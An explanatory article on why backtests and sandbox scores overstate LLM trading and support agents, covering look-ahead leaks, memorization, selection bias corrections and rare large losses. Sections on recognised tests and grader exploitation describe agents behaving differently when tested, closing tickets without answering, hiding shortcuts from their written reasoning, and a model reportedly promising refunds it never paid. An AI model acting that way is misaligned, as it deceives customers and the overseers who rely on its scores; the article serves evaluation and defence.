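Suppose a company raises its profit forecast at 6 p.m. on March 3, 2026. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date lets the strategy buy at 9:30 that morning, more than eight hours before the news came out, and profit from the next day's rise. Every date in the data is correct, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

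In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang measured how much a similar mistake inflates returns, using a simple rule that buys a share for one day after good earnings news and shorts it after bad. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the closing price. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline appeared only at its publication time and trades waited for the next market opening. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for all of the apparent profit.

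Showing an agent news early raises its returns only if the simulator also fills the order at a price from before the news. When Wang showed language model agents the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next opening, the agents' returns did not measurably improve, because the opening price already reflected the news.

The benchmark looks for leaks by replaying an agent's recorded replies on copies of the market in which the data after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the method, and it missed 12 because the agent didn't trade on the chosen days. When the check was moved to trading days, it caught all 48. A company that builds a sandbox from old support tickets could do the same by scrambling everything staff added after each ticket arrived, such as a "refunded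 on Friday" note that gives away the answer to Monday's ticket.

Survivorship bias arises earlier, when the tester chooses which shares to include and leaves out companies that later shrank or failed. Wang's 56 shares are in companies that are large today. Investing equally in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because a tester in 2026 knows which companies stayed large. Of the 80 trading studies that Xia and colleagues examined, 48 reported some control for this. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific evidence in 14 studies and found none that reconstructed past lists of shares or dealt with companies that dropped out. A ticket archive has the same flaw if it keeps only the tickets that staff resolved.

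### What the model remembers

Correct timestamps can't remove what a model learned in training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic figures by name and date. For dates before October 2023, when its training data ends, it gave unemployment rates to a tenth of a point and the exact level of the S&P 500 on some days.

Telling the model to ignore what it knew did not help. When the researchers instructed it to use nothing from after 2010 and predict whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its real training cutoff. For quarters after that cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were fewer than ten of them.

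Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a model's forecasting skill on dates covered by its training data, because skill and memory would both produce the right answer. A wrong answer doesn't rule out memory, since the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Memory can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. A model asked to judge the tone of a 2007 article about housing may call it negative because its training data covers the 2008 financial crisis.

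One check is to compare an agent's returns before and after the cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o in the second and third quarters of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market returned between 13% and 14% in both periods, but in the later one the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

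A similar comparison in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) illustrates that two periods with the same market return can still differ in difficulty. Alpha in the table is the return minus the return from buying and holding the same five technology shares.

| Strategy | Alpha in 2021 (points) | Alpha in 2024 (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
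| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Alpha also fell by ten points for random trades, which don't depend on memory, so a good part of the language models' decline might have other causes. Pitinf, a commercial family of models, is a better control because its knowledge ends in January 2020, which makes both periods new to it. None of its three models declined, but the smallest nearly matched buy-and-hold in both periods, as would any agent that just kept its shares. Five stocks and two half-years are also too few to estimate how much memory adds to a backtest.

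Li and colleagues got more direct evidence by leaking the answers on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested it on the first half of 2022. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, while its accuracy on data it hadn't seen fell by about a fifth. Memory can clearly inflate a backtest, but the experiment didn't measure how much it inflated the published ones.

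### 91 runs with controls for look-ahead

Wang's main study gave agents the chance to use such memories and checked whether they did. Six small and mid-size models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded the 56 shares in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. The agents decided what to trade after every fifth day's close, and their orders filled at the next opening, with costs. They saw real company names and dates in "named" runs, and aliases, day numbers and rescaled prices in "blind" runs.

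None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to styles, such as growth shares or recent winners, explained a median 78% of the return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which changed the aliases in blind runs, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run per model would not have been enough to rank most of them.

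The lack of significant alpha in any single run is fairly weak evidence. The typical standard error was about 7 points a year, so even an agent with a true alpha of 10% would usually not have reached significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also compared each trade with trades in random shares from the same sector on the same day. The agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Two of the models earned about as much without headlines as with them.

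Some of the models had retained information about past share moves from training. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual shares had moved during 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For dates after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

But Luna doesn't seem to have traded on that memory. In 2020, its return averaged 0.9% in blind runs and 14.4% in named ones, which on its own would look like memory of the rebound. In 2022, its return was lower with real names, at −9.7% instead of −3.7%. Luna had more market exposure in both years when it saw real names, which raised its return in 2020 and lowered it in 2022. A model using its memory would have held fewer shares in 2022.

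Memory of a test period therefore doesn't always raise the score, and a deployer can't use a recall test alone to work out how much to subtract. The agents in the before-and-after comparisons may have drawn more on their memories because their software was more elaborate than that of Wang's agents, which called the model once per decision and had no tools. Larger models might also behave differently from the six in the study.

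### The Alpha Illusion and its reporting rules

In May 2026, Ye, Han and colleagues argued in *The Alpha Illusion* that reported alpha from language model traders is not evidence that anyone should deploy them. They say public results can't yet distinguish predictive ability from leaked information, missing costs and the luck of a short sample, according to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* in the finance newsletter harbourfrontquant.

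In their view, better tests would still leave three problems. A model's expressed confidence is not a probability that a trader can bet on. A persuasive story about a company doesn't produce a correctly sized order. A model may also have built-in preferences, such as one for well-known technology companies, that amount to undisclosed exposure. The 78% figure in Wang's study suggests that exposure can account for most of what an agent earns.

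The paper proposes six minimum reporting rules. They are meant to show whether a study offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a system ready for deployment or proof of autonomous trading ability, so that reviewers can ask for matching evidence. The paper also recommends using the language model to extract information from text and separate quantitative models to make forecasts and control risk.

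Xu and colleagues set out six requirements of their own. A study should report

- when each input became available, and when orders executed
- the exact model version and where its training data ends
- how and when the researchers chose the shares
- commissions and at least one other cost
- how the researchers chose the final configuration, with at least three complete runs
- separate results for at least two kinds of market

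Of the 18 studies reviewed, none fully met any of the first five requirements, and four met the last. Eleven of the 16 studies to which the training-data requirement applied didn't address it. Poor reporting prevents readers from finding out whether a result is biased, but it doesn't prove that it is. The same applies when a sandbox score of 80% is reported without stating whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended.

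### Leaked tasks and recognised tests

A model may already know the answers to a public agent benchmark, just as it may already know old share prices. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the coding test described earlier, come from open-source projects, so the accepted fixes are public. A model that produces the right fix may have worked it out, read it in training, or looked it up if it had web access during the test. A company's private tickets are safer, unless the developer has already used them to tune the agent.

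An agent that doesn't know the answers may still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might check its work more carefully, refuse fewer requests or follow rules it would ignore in live use. Simulated customers could reveal the test, because they tend to write in fuller sentences than real customers do.

A deployer can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, records and messages. If the scores differ, the agent is responding to the presentation. If they don't, the agent may have ignored the signs or recognised both versions as tests. Asking the agent whether it noticed a test gives only a lower bound on how often it does, because it may notice without saying so.

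### When agents exploit the grader

If the grader counts closed tickets, a support agent can score well by closing them without answering. In live use, the same behavior would leave customers without help and might still look good on the company's dashboard.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in the simulated vending business, where it raised its final balance by promising refunds and not paying them. To find out how much of a score comes from such behavior, a deployer has to inspect the agent's runs. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its trials, and a reviewer finds that it cheated in a tenth of those passes. Its success rate without cheating would be at least 72%, and could be higher if it could have completed some of those tasks properly. The deployer could measure that rate by closing the loophole and repeating the trials.

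An agent may take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so the reviewer should compare the agent's actions and the final state of the system with what the task required. The review should also cover anything the agent did outside the sandbox, which may not be sealed.

### What each check can establish

**Fresh tasks**, written after the model's training ended, can't have been in its training data. If an agent completes 80% of old tasks and 68% of fresh ones, it may remember the old ones, or the fresh ones may be harder. A second model that has seen neither set can help separate the two explanations. If its score falls from 60% to 55%, difficulty probably accounts for about five points of the first agent's 12-point drop, and memory could explain the other seven.

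The training cutoff also needs checking, since the developer's statement is usually the only evidence for it. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests when a model's financial knowledge actually ends, using questions about facts from each month. The tasks stop being fresh once a newer model has trained on them.

**Delayed scoring.** The agent can commit to an answer before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes how live forecasting benchmarks do this by asking about unresolved events. The agent can't remember the outcome or look it up, but results come slowly and cover only the conditions during the weeks of the test. Delayed scoring doesn't suit tasks such as refunds, where the correct answer already exists. It also doesn't show whether the agent could have acted on its forecast. Testing that requires a prospective trial with real stakes.

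**Altered names and dates.** Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising the source. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from company earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time. An agent's score may therefore stay the same because it still recognises the original material, or fall because the changes removed information it legitimately needed.

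A tester learns more by changing the correct answer. If the tester shortens a shop's refund period from 30 days to 14 and the agent still applies 30, the agent isn't using the policy it was given. Li and colleagues altered prices, news and other inputs in this way, and the five agents kept between 69% and 82% of their predictions. Some of those predictions may have stayed the same because an agent nearly always answers "buy", whatever the news.

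Another approach is to look for signs of memorization in the results without changing the tasks. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model's apparent predictive power depends on how well it has memorized the material. If so, the model may be recalling answers, but the companies that appear most in its training data may also be easier to forecast.

**Comparison with real usage.** This check can reveal whether the agent behaves differently in a test, while the other checks mostly concern what it knows. The tester takes a sample of past live requests, restores each customer's records to their state at the time, and reruns the requests in the sandbox with the same model and harness. The tester then compares the agent's actions with what it did live. If the agent verified a customer's identity in 98% of sandbox refunds but only 85% of the matching live ones, its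 sandbox score overstates how carefully it works.

Even then, the cause could be a slow identity service that the sandbox doesn't reproduce, so the tester would have to add that delay and rerun the sample. The comparison also needs live records, which a company doesn't have before its first deployment. The company could start with logs from a similar agent, but those would only show how that agent behaves.

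## Correcting for picking the best of many results

When developers try many prompts, models and settings and keep the agent that scores best, its score can be misleading even if it never saw the test's answers. Part of its lead over the others is luck, which won't carry over to live use. Investors often choose strategies by their backtests, and they have worked out how large this error can be.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

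Suppose 100 strategies have no value, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. In a one-year backtest, their measured ratios will scatter around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1. Around 16 will show a ratio above 1, and the best will show about 2.5 on average. An investor who saw only the best backtest would think the strategy was excellent.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate the average best result as

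E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

N is the number of strategies, whose results must be independent. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. For 100 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53.

Luck matters less over a longer period. With y years of data, the standard deviation of a worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is 1/√y, so the average best result is E[max]/√y. The minimum backtest length is the number of years that brings this down to a chosen ratio S:

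minimum length = (E[max]/S)².

| Independent strategies tried | Average best Sharpe ratio after one year | Years needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

On the assumptions Bailey and colleagues make, someone who tries 45 strategies on five years of data has about a 44% chance of finding a worthless one with a ratio of 1. The chance reaches 90% only at around 180 strategies, so their warning that anyone who tries more than 45 is almost guaranteed to find one is too strong. But 44% is still far too high, so a backtest should be well over the minimum length.

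### The deflated Sharpe ratio

An investor who already has a backtest can ask whether its result is better than luck and searching would explain. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a measure that also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, writes it as

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²) ), with SR₀ = √V × E[max].

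| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SR | Measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as per day |
| SR₀ | Average best ratio from N worthless strategies, which serves as the hurdle |
| V | Variance of the Sharpe ratio estimates |
| T | Number of returns in the record |
| γ₃ | Skewness, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains |
| γ₄ | Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are common |
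| Φ | Probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets |

Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, or 0.094 per day, over five years (1,260 trading days). If the estimates vary only by luck, √V is about 0.028 and the hurdle is 0.071 per day, or 1.13 a year. With normally distributed returns, the DSR is 79%, which fails the usual 95% standard. If the investor had tried only this one strategy, the hurdle would be zero and the same backtest would pass with a DSR above 99.9%.

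The 79% isn't the probability that the strategy works, because that probability also depends on how common good strategies are. ADIA Lab's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists a similar mistake, confusing p-values with the probability that an investment is effective, among the reasons investors trust Sharpe ratios too much.

After many trials, a short test can be nearly impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had recorded 545 trials when it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of data. One strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came near that. Even a very good strategy would probably have failed, so the result doesn't prove that these were worthless.

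### How backtested strategies did later

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of results on data its author hadn't used. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

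The relationship is weak partly because the follow-up period was short. Over six months, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only 11% of the variation in the six-month ratios. Under that assumption, 2.5% is still a poor result, but it is closer to the best possible one than it looks.

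Two other findings are stronger evidence of selection. Algorithms whose authors had run more backtests fell further short of their backtested results. Wiecki and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on many features of each backtest, and it explained 17% of the variation among algorithms left out of its training. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more informative than the Sharpe ratio. The backtests contained useful information, but the Sharpe ratio, which authors were trying to maximize, had lost most of its value as a forecast.

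In the forum discussion of the paper, the winner of Quantopian's first contest said he had chosen his stocks by searching the web for lists of those that did well during the backtest period. His algorithm performed very well in the month-long contest and then very badly afterward.

Professionals' backtests have also held up badly. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared backtested and live results for 215 "alternative beta" strategies, which are rule-based strategies that investment banks sell to clients. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). The median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73%. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio in live trading.

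The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. Picking the best of many results would produce this pattern, because designers can try more versions of a strategy that has more adjustable parts.

Selection may not explain the whole fall. *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* (LeCompte) reports median ratios of 1.20 in the backtest and 0.31 live. Over 10.7 years, luck gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the drop of 0.89 is nearly three standard deviations. A bank would have to pick the best of around 300 independent versions of a typical product to produce that drop by luck alone. A computer can easily try that many, but some of the fall could also come from worse markets after launch, or from designers who already knew which kinds of strategy had done well.

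The sample also has a selection problem. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) notes that the researchers started with a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept those with enough data. If banks tended to withdraw failing products early, the true fall was even larger.

### Separating selection from competition

A strategy can also stop working because other investors copy it. McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* separates this effect from selection using the delay between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. Few investors know about the finding during the delay, and returns from that period could not have influenced the researchers' choice of strategy.

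"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" examined 97 company or share characteristics that published studies had found to predict returns. For each one, it built a paper portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorted the fifth with the lowest.

| Period | Average return per month | Estimated fall from the original study |
|---|---|---|
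| Original study | 0.58% | |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that selection could account for, because traders who read the papers before publication may have caused part of that fall. They attribute at least the other 32 points to investors trading on the published findings. Returns after publication were lowest for predictors based on shares that are cheap and easy to trade, which is consistent with competition being the cause. Trading costs don't explain the falls, because the returns in all three periods are paper returns, which exclude those costs.

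Most agents stay useful after competitors read about them, so the 26% is a better comparison than the 58% for selection in a sandbox. The original studies covered 27 years on average, much longer than the banks' backtests, so luck had less effect on their results. That is probably one reason the academic findings held up better than the banks' products.

Researchers disagree about how much of the academic work is sound. Bailey and colleagues cite Harvey, Liu and Zhu's conclusion that most claimed findings about what predicts share returns are probably false. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen reply in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023) that most of the 153 factors they studied can be replicated and the findings also hold in data from 93 countries. Their statistical model uses evidence about each factor to help estimate related ones, and it pulls extreme estimates towards more typical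 values.

Chen and Zimmermann, in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), estimate that selection inflated published returns by only about 12%. They argue that returns vary too much across predictors for most of them to be luck. Their estimate is consistent with McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26%.

These replies are convincing for findings that have passed a journal's review and rest on decades of data, but not for the typical Quantopian algorithm. A prompt that a team picked last week from 50 candidates is much more like that algorithm than like a published factor.

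### Why a flat 50% cut is wrong

In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2015) call it a serious mistake to simply halve a backtested Sharpe ratio, as many investors do, because halving is too lenient with weak results and too harsh with strong ones.

Their method starts by multiplying the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years, which gives a t-ratio. From this they calculate p, the probability that a single worthless strategy would do at least this well or this badly. If the investor tried N independent strategies, the probability that at least one would be this extreme is

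p_N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

They then find the Sharpe ratio that would have had this larger probability in a single test. For example, a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 results, p_N is 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.32, about 60% lower.

The size of the cut depends heavily on the strength of the original result. Harvey and Liu's working paper applies the method to three well-known strategies: buying shares with high earnings relative to their price, momentum, and "betting against beta", which buys shares that move less than the market and shorts those that move more.

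| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-ratio | Cut if best of 10 | Cut if best of 50 | Cut if best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings to price | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

In their broader calculations, the cut was almost always more than 50% for ratios below 0.4 and at most 25% for ratios above 1. But those limits can't apply to every length of backtest. In another example, a ratio of 0.91 over ten years is cut by 52% after 100 tests. Betting against beta has a somewhat lower ratio, but it is cut by only 9%, largely because its record is about 87 years long. A high score on a short test therefore doesn't justify a small cut, because it isn't strong evidence.

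The corrections can also disagree. For the earlier strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, Harvey and Liu's simple formula gives an 8% chance that the best of 100 worthless strategies would look so extreme. That nearly meets the usual 5% standard, while the deflated Sharpe ratio of 79% is far below 95%. The deflated ratio is stricter because it tests whether the strategy's true ratio is above the hurdle, not just above zero.

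Harvey and Liu prefer a more lenient method for most investment decisions, which limits the share of chosen strategies that are worthless. They would keep the stricter method, which tries to avoid even one false discovery, for cases such as a space mission, where one failure is catastrophic. Their reduced ratio is a measure of how strong the evidence is after accounting for the search, not a forecast of live performance.

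### Twenty versions of one agent

Suppose a company tests 20 configurations of a support agent, with different prompts and settings. Each has a true success rate of 60% and attempts 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The best of 20 scores is expected to be 1.90 standard deviations above the mean (E[max] = 1.90), so the best configuration will score about 60 + 1.90 × 4.9 = 69%.

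If the company deploys that configuration, its success rate will fall by about nine points even if the sandbox is perfect. The company might then spend weeks looking for a fault in the sandbox. With 400 tasks per configuration, the best score would be about 65%, because quadrupling the number of tasks halves the effect of luck.

Trying 20 configurations is reasonable, because if some really are better than others, the highest scorer will probably be one of the good ones. But it's a mistake to use its winning score as the forecast of how it will perform.

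### Shared tasks and similar configurations

The 69% figure assumes that every configuration has a 60% chance on every task and that the configurations' results are independent. In practice, all 20 configurations usually attempt the same tasks, and some tasks are much harder than others.

Suppose every configuration always passes 50 of the 100 tasks, always fails 30, and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. The true success rate on this set is still 60%, but luck now affects only 20 tasks. The standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the best score to about 64%. If the result of every task were certain, all 20 configurations would score exactly 60%.

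Testing every configuration on the same tasks adds an error that comparing their scores can't reveal. If the 100 tasks happen to be easier than the company's live tickets, all 20 scores will be too high. The winner's score may be far too high even if its lead is small.

Luck can also have less effect on the best score when the configurations are similar. In finance, a rule based on 50 days of prices and another based on 51 days make nearly the same trades, so testing both counts as little more than one trial. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how many independent trials a search is equivalent to. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses this effective number in its correction instead of the full count of configurations. If the 20 configurations in the original example were equivalent to five independent ones, the best score would be about 66%.

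But two language model agents with nearly identical prompts can score differently by chance, as the differences between repeated runs in Wang's study showed. Twenty copies of one prompt could therefore produce almost the full nine-point error. A tester should estimate the effective number from how often the configurations pass and fail the same tasks, not from how similar their prompts look.

Reusing tasks is worse when developers read the failures and rewrite the prompt to fix them. A new instruction may help with one odd ticket in the test but have no effect on other tickets, or even make the results on them worse. Bailey and colleagues describe a trader who adds rules to remove specific trades that lost money in the backtest. Formulas that assume N independent attempts don't correct for this, because each attempt uses what the developers learned from the last.

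### Four remedies

A company should record every attempt, including the prompts it abandoned after a few bad results. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether 69% is impressive. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* increased its recorded trial count from 545 to 1,620 after an exploratory study, and used the larger number to judge the strategies from that study. For an agent, the record should also include changes to the model, tools and grader, since each gives the team another chance to pick a favorable score.

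The company should also keep some tasks untouched until it has made its choice. Wiecki advised Quantopian's users to set aside the latest six months of data, test on it once at the end, and discard any idea that did badly. Harvey and Liu point out that researchers who revise a failed strategy and retest it on the same data no longer have a true final test, and outsiders can't easily tell that this has happened. Holding back data also leaves less for the search, so a good strategy may never reach the final test.

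Using the reserved tasks to choose among finalists brings back the original problem. If three equally good agents each attempt 100 reserved tasks, the highest score will be about four points too high on average. *VST* (2026), which describes a search for trading strategies by AI agents, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. It says that its holdout data protected this figure from look-ahead bias but not from selection bias. Testing a single final agent on 100 new tasks avoids selection bias, but the result can still easily be off by five points either way.

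A stricter version uses data that doesn't exist yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. A company can do the same by committing to an agent today and testing it on next month's tickets.

The tester can estimate how much of the spread between scores is luck by running identical copies of one configuration on the same tasks. If the best of 20 identical copies beats their average by six points, and the best of 20 different configurations also beats their average by six, the company has no good evidence that any configuration is better than the rest. This comparison accounts for tasks that every copy passes or fails, which the simple formula ignores, but it doesn't show whether the tasks resemble live ones.

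Finally, the tester can shrink each score towards the average. A simple estimate of a configuration's true success rate is

estimate = m + (1 − n²/s²)(x − m),

where x is its score, m is the average score of all the configurations, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and n is the standard deviation among identical copies. If n is larger than s, the tester uses m for all of them.

For example, suppose the scores of 20 configurations average 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the scores of 20 identical copies have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Luck accounts for about two thirds of the variance (24/36), so the tester keeps only a third of each configuration's lead over the average. A configuration that scored 72% gets an estimate of 64%. With 20 scores in each group, both standard deviations are uncertain by about a sixth, and the share to keep could easily be anywhere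 from none to more than half.

This formula cuts every lead by the same proportion, which suits configurations that differ only in small details. If 19 configurations use one model and the twentieth uses a much stronger one, pulling the twentieth's score towards the others' average could hide a real improvement. Harvey and Liu's argument for a smaller cut would then apply if the lead held up on enough tasks.

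## Looking for rare, large losses

An average score can be accurate for ordinary tasks but miss a rare loss that decides whether an agent is worth deploying. Suppose a support agent earns its company $4 per ticket, but once in 10,000 tickets it deletes a customer's records, which costs the company $100,000. The deletions cost an average of $10 per ticket, so the company loses $6 per ticket overall. A sandbox test of a few hundred tickets would very probably contain no deletions and show a profit of $4 per ticket.

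Trading strategies with the same pattern have high Sharpe ratios in backtests that happen not to include the loss, because their returns are good and hardly vary. An investor who picks the strategy with the best backtest out of many is therefore quite likely to pick one of these.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, its chance of getting through n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So after n runs with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

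| Runs with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So 300 clean runs can't rule out 100 failures a day. A single failure in the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A tester who fixes that failure and counts the other 299 runs as clean is assuming that the fix caused no new failures.

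The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks tried ten times each, and failure depends entirely on the task, ten attempts at a task provide no more information than one. The limit is then 3/30, or 10%.

The DX Research Group, the laboratory behind the two fleets of trading agents described earlier, measured a similar effect. Positions opened on the same day share a market, so confidence intervals that treated them as independent were about 2.5 times too narrow. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so each position was worth only about a sixth of an independent one. At that rate, 300 clean runs count as 48, and the limit is about 6%. Support tickets may be less correlated than trades, but if all 300 runs use the same copy of the software, they count as one run for any fault that depends on which copy is running.

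### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the router malfunctioned for 45 minutes and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of mistakes.

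The fault was in old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders until they had filled the customer's whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated it again, it would send orders indefinitely.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code for the program to replace Power Peg, and reused the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

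On August 1, the first orders for the program arrived before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so they began running Power Peg too.

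By the end, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and was short another $3.15 billion. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Why no backtest could have found the fault

A backtest examines decisions about what to trade, but Knight's customers had made those decisions, and the fault was in the software that carried them out. More accurate price data wouldn't have exposed it. Past data contained no orders for the exchange's program, which started that morning. The new code worked, so it would probably have passed a sandbox test too.

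Yet the fault would have been easy to find by testing Knight's actual servers against a simulated exchange. If the router spread orders evenly, 20 test orders carrying the reused flag would have had a 93% chance of reaching the eighth server at least once, and sending one to each server would have ensured that one did. The disaster was rare in that nothing like it appeared in Knight's records, but the malfunction was close to guaranteed on that server. Thousands of clean runs on the other seven would not have exposed it.

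Even a replay that included the faulty orders would have had the wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

### 205 liquidations among 6,400 positions

The DX Research Group's second fleet, DXAP, shows how a few trades can account for most of the losses even when nothing as dramatic happens. Users created its agents by writing a strategy and setting five sliders, including risk and trading frequency. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price and never expire, at live prices from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange.

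They traded with leverage. At five times leverage, $1,000 of collateral supports a $5,000 position, and a 20% price move in the wrong direction uses up the collateral. The exchange forcibly closes the position before that happens, which is called liquidation.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers 6,400 DXAP positions that closed between June 8 and July 24, 2026. Only 205 of them, or 3.2%, ended in liquidation, but those accounted for 74% of the gross loss. A random sample of 20 positions would have had about an even chance of containing no liquidations. A tester whose sample contained none would have estimated the average gross loss at roughly a quarter of its true size.

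The agents didn't reduce their leverage in riskier markets. The researchers sorted the positions into six groups by how much prices had been moving, and the median leverage was five in every group. The typical price move was about 0.3% an hour in the calmest group and about 1.8% in the wildest, or 1.5% and 8.6% a day if hourly moves are independent. At five times leverage, a 20% move uses up the collateral. That is 13 typical daily moves in the calmest group but little more than two in the wildest. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the wildest, though the third-calmest group had the highest rate, at 4.6%.

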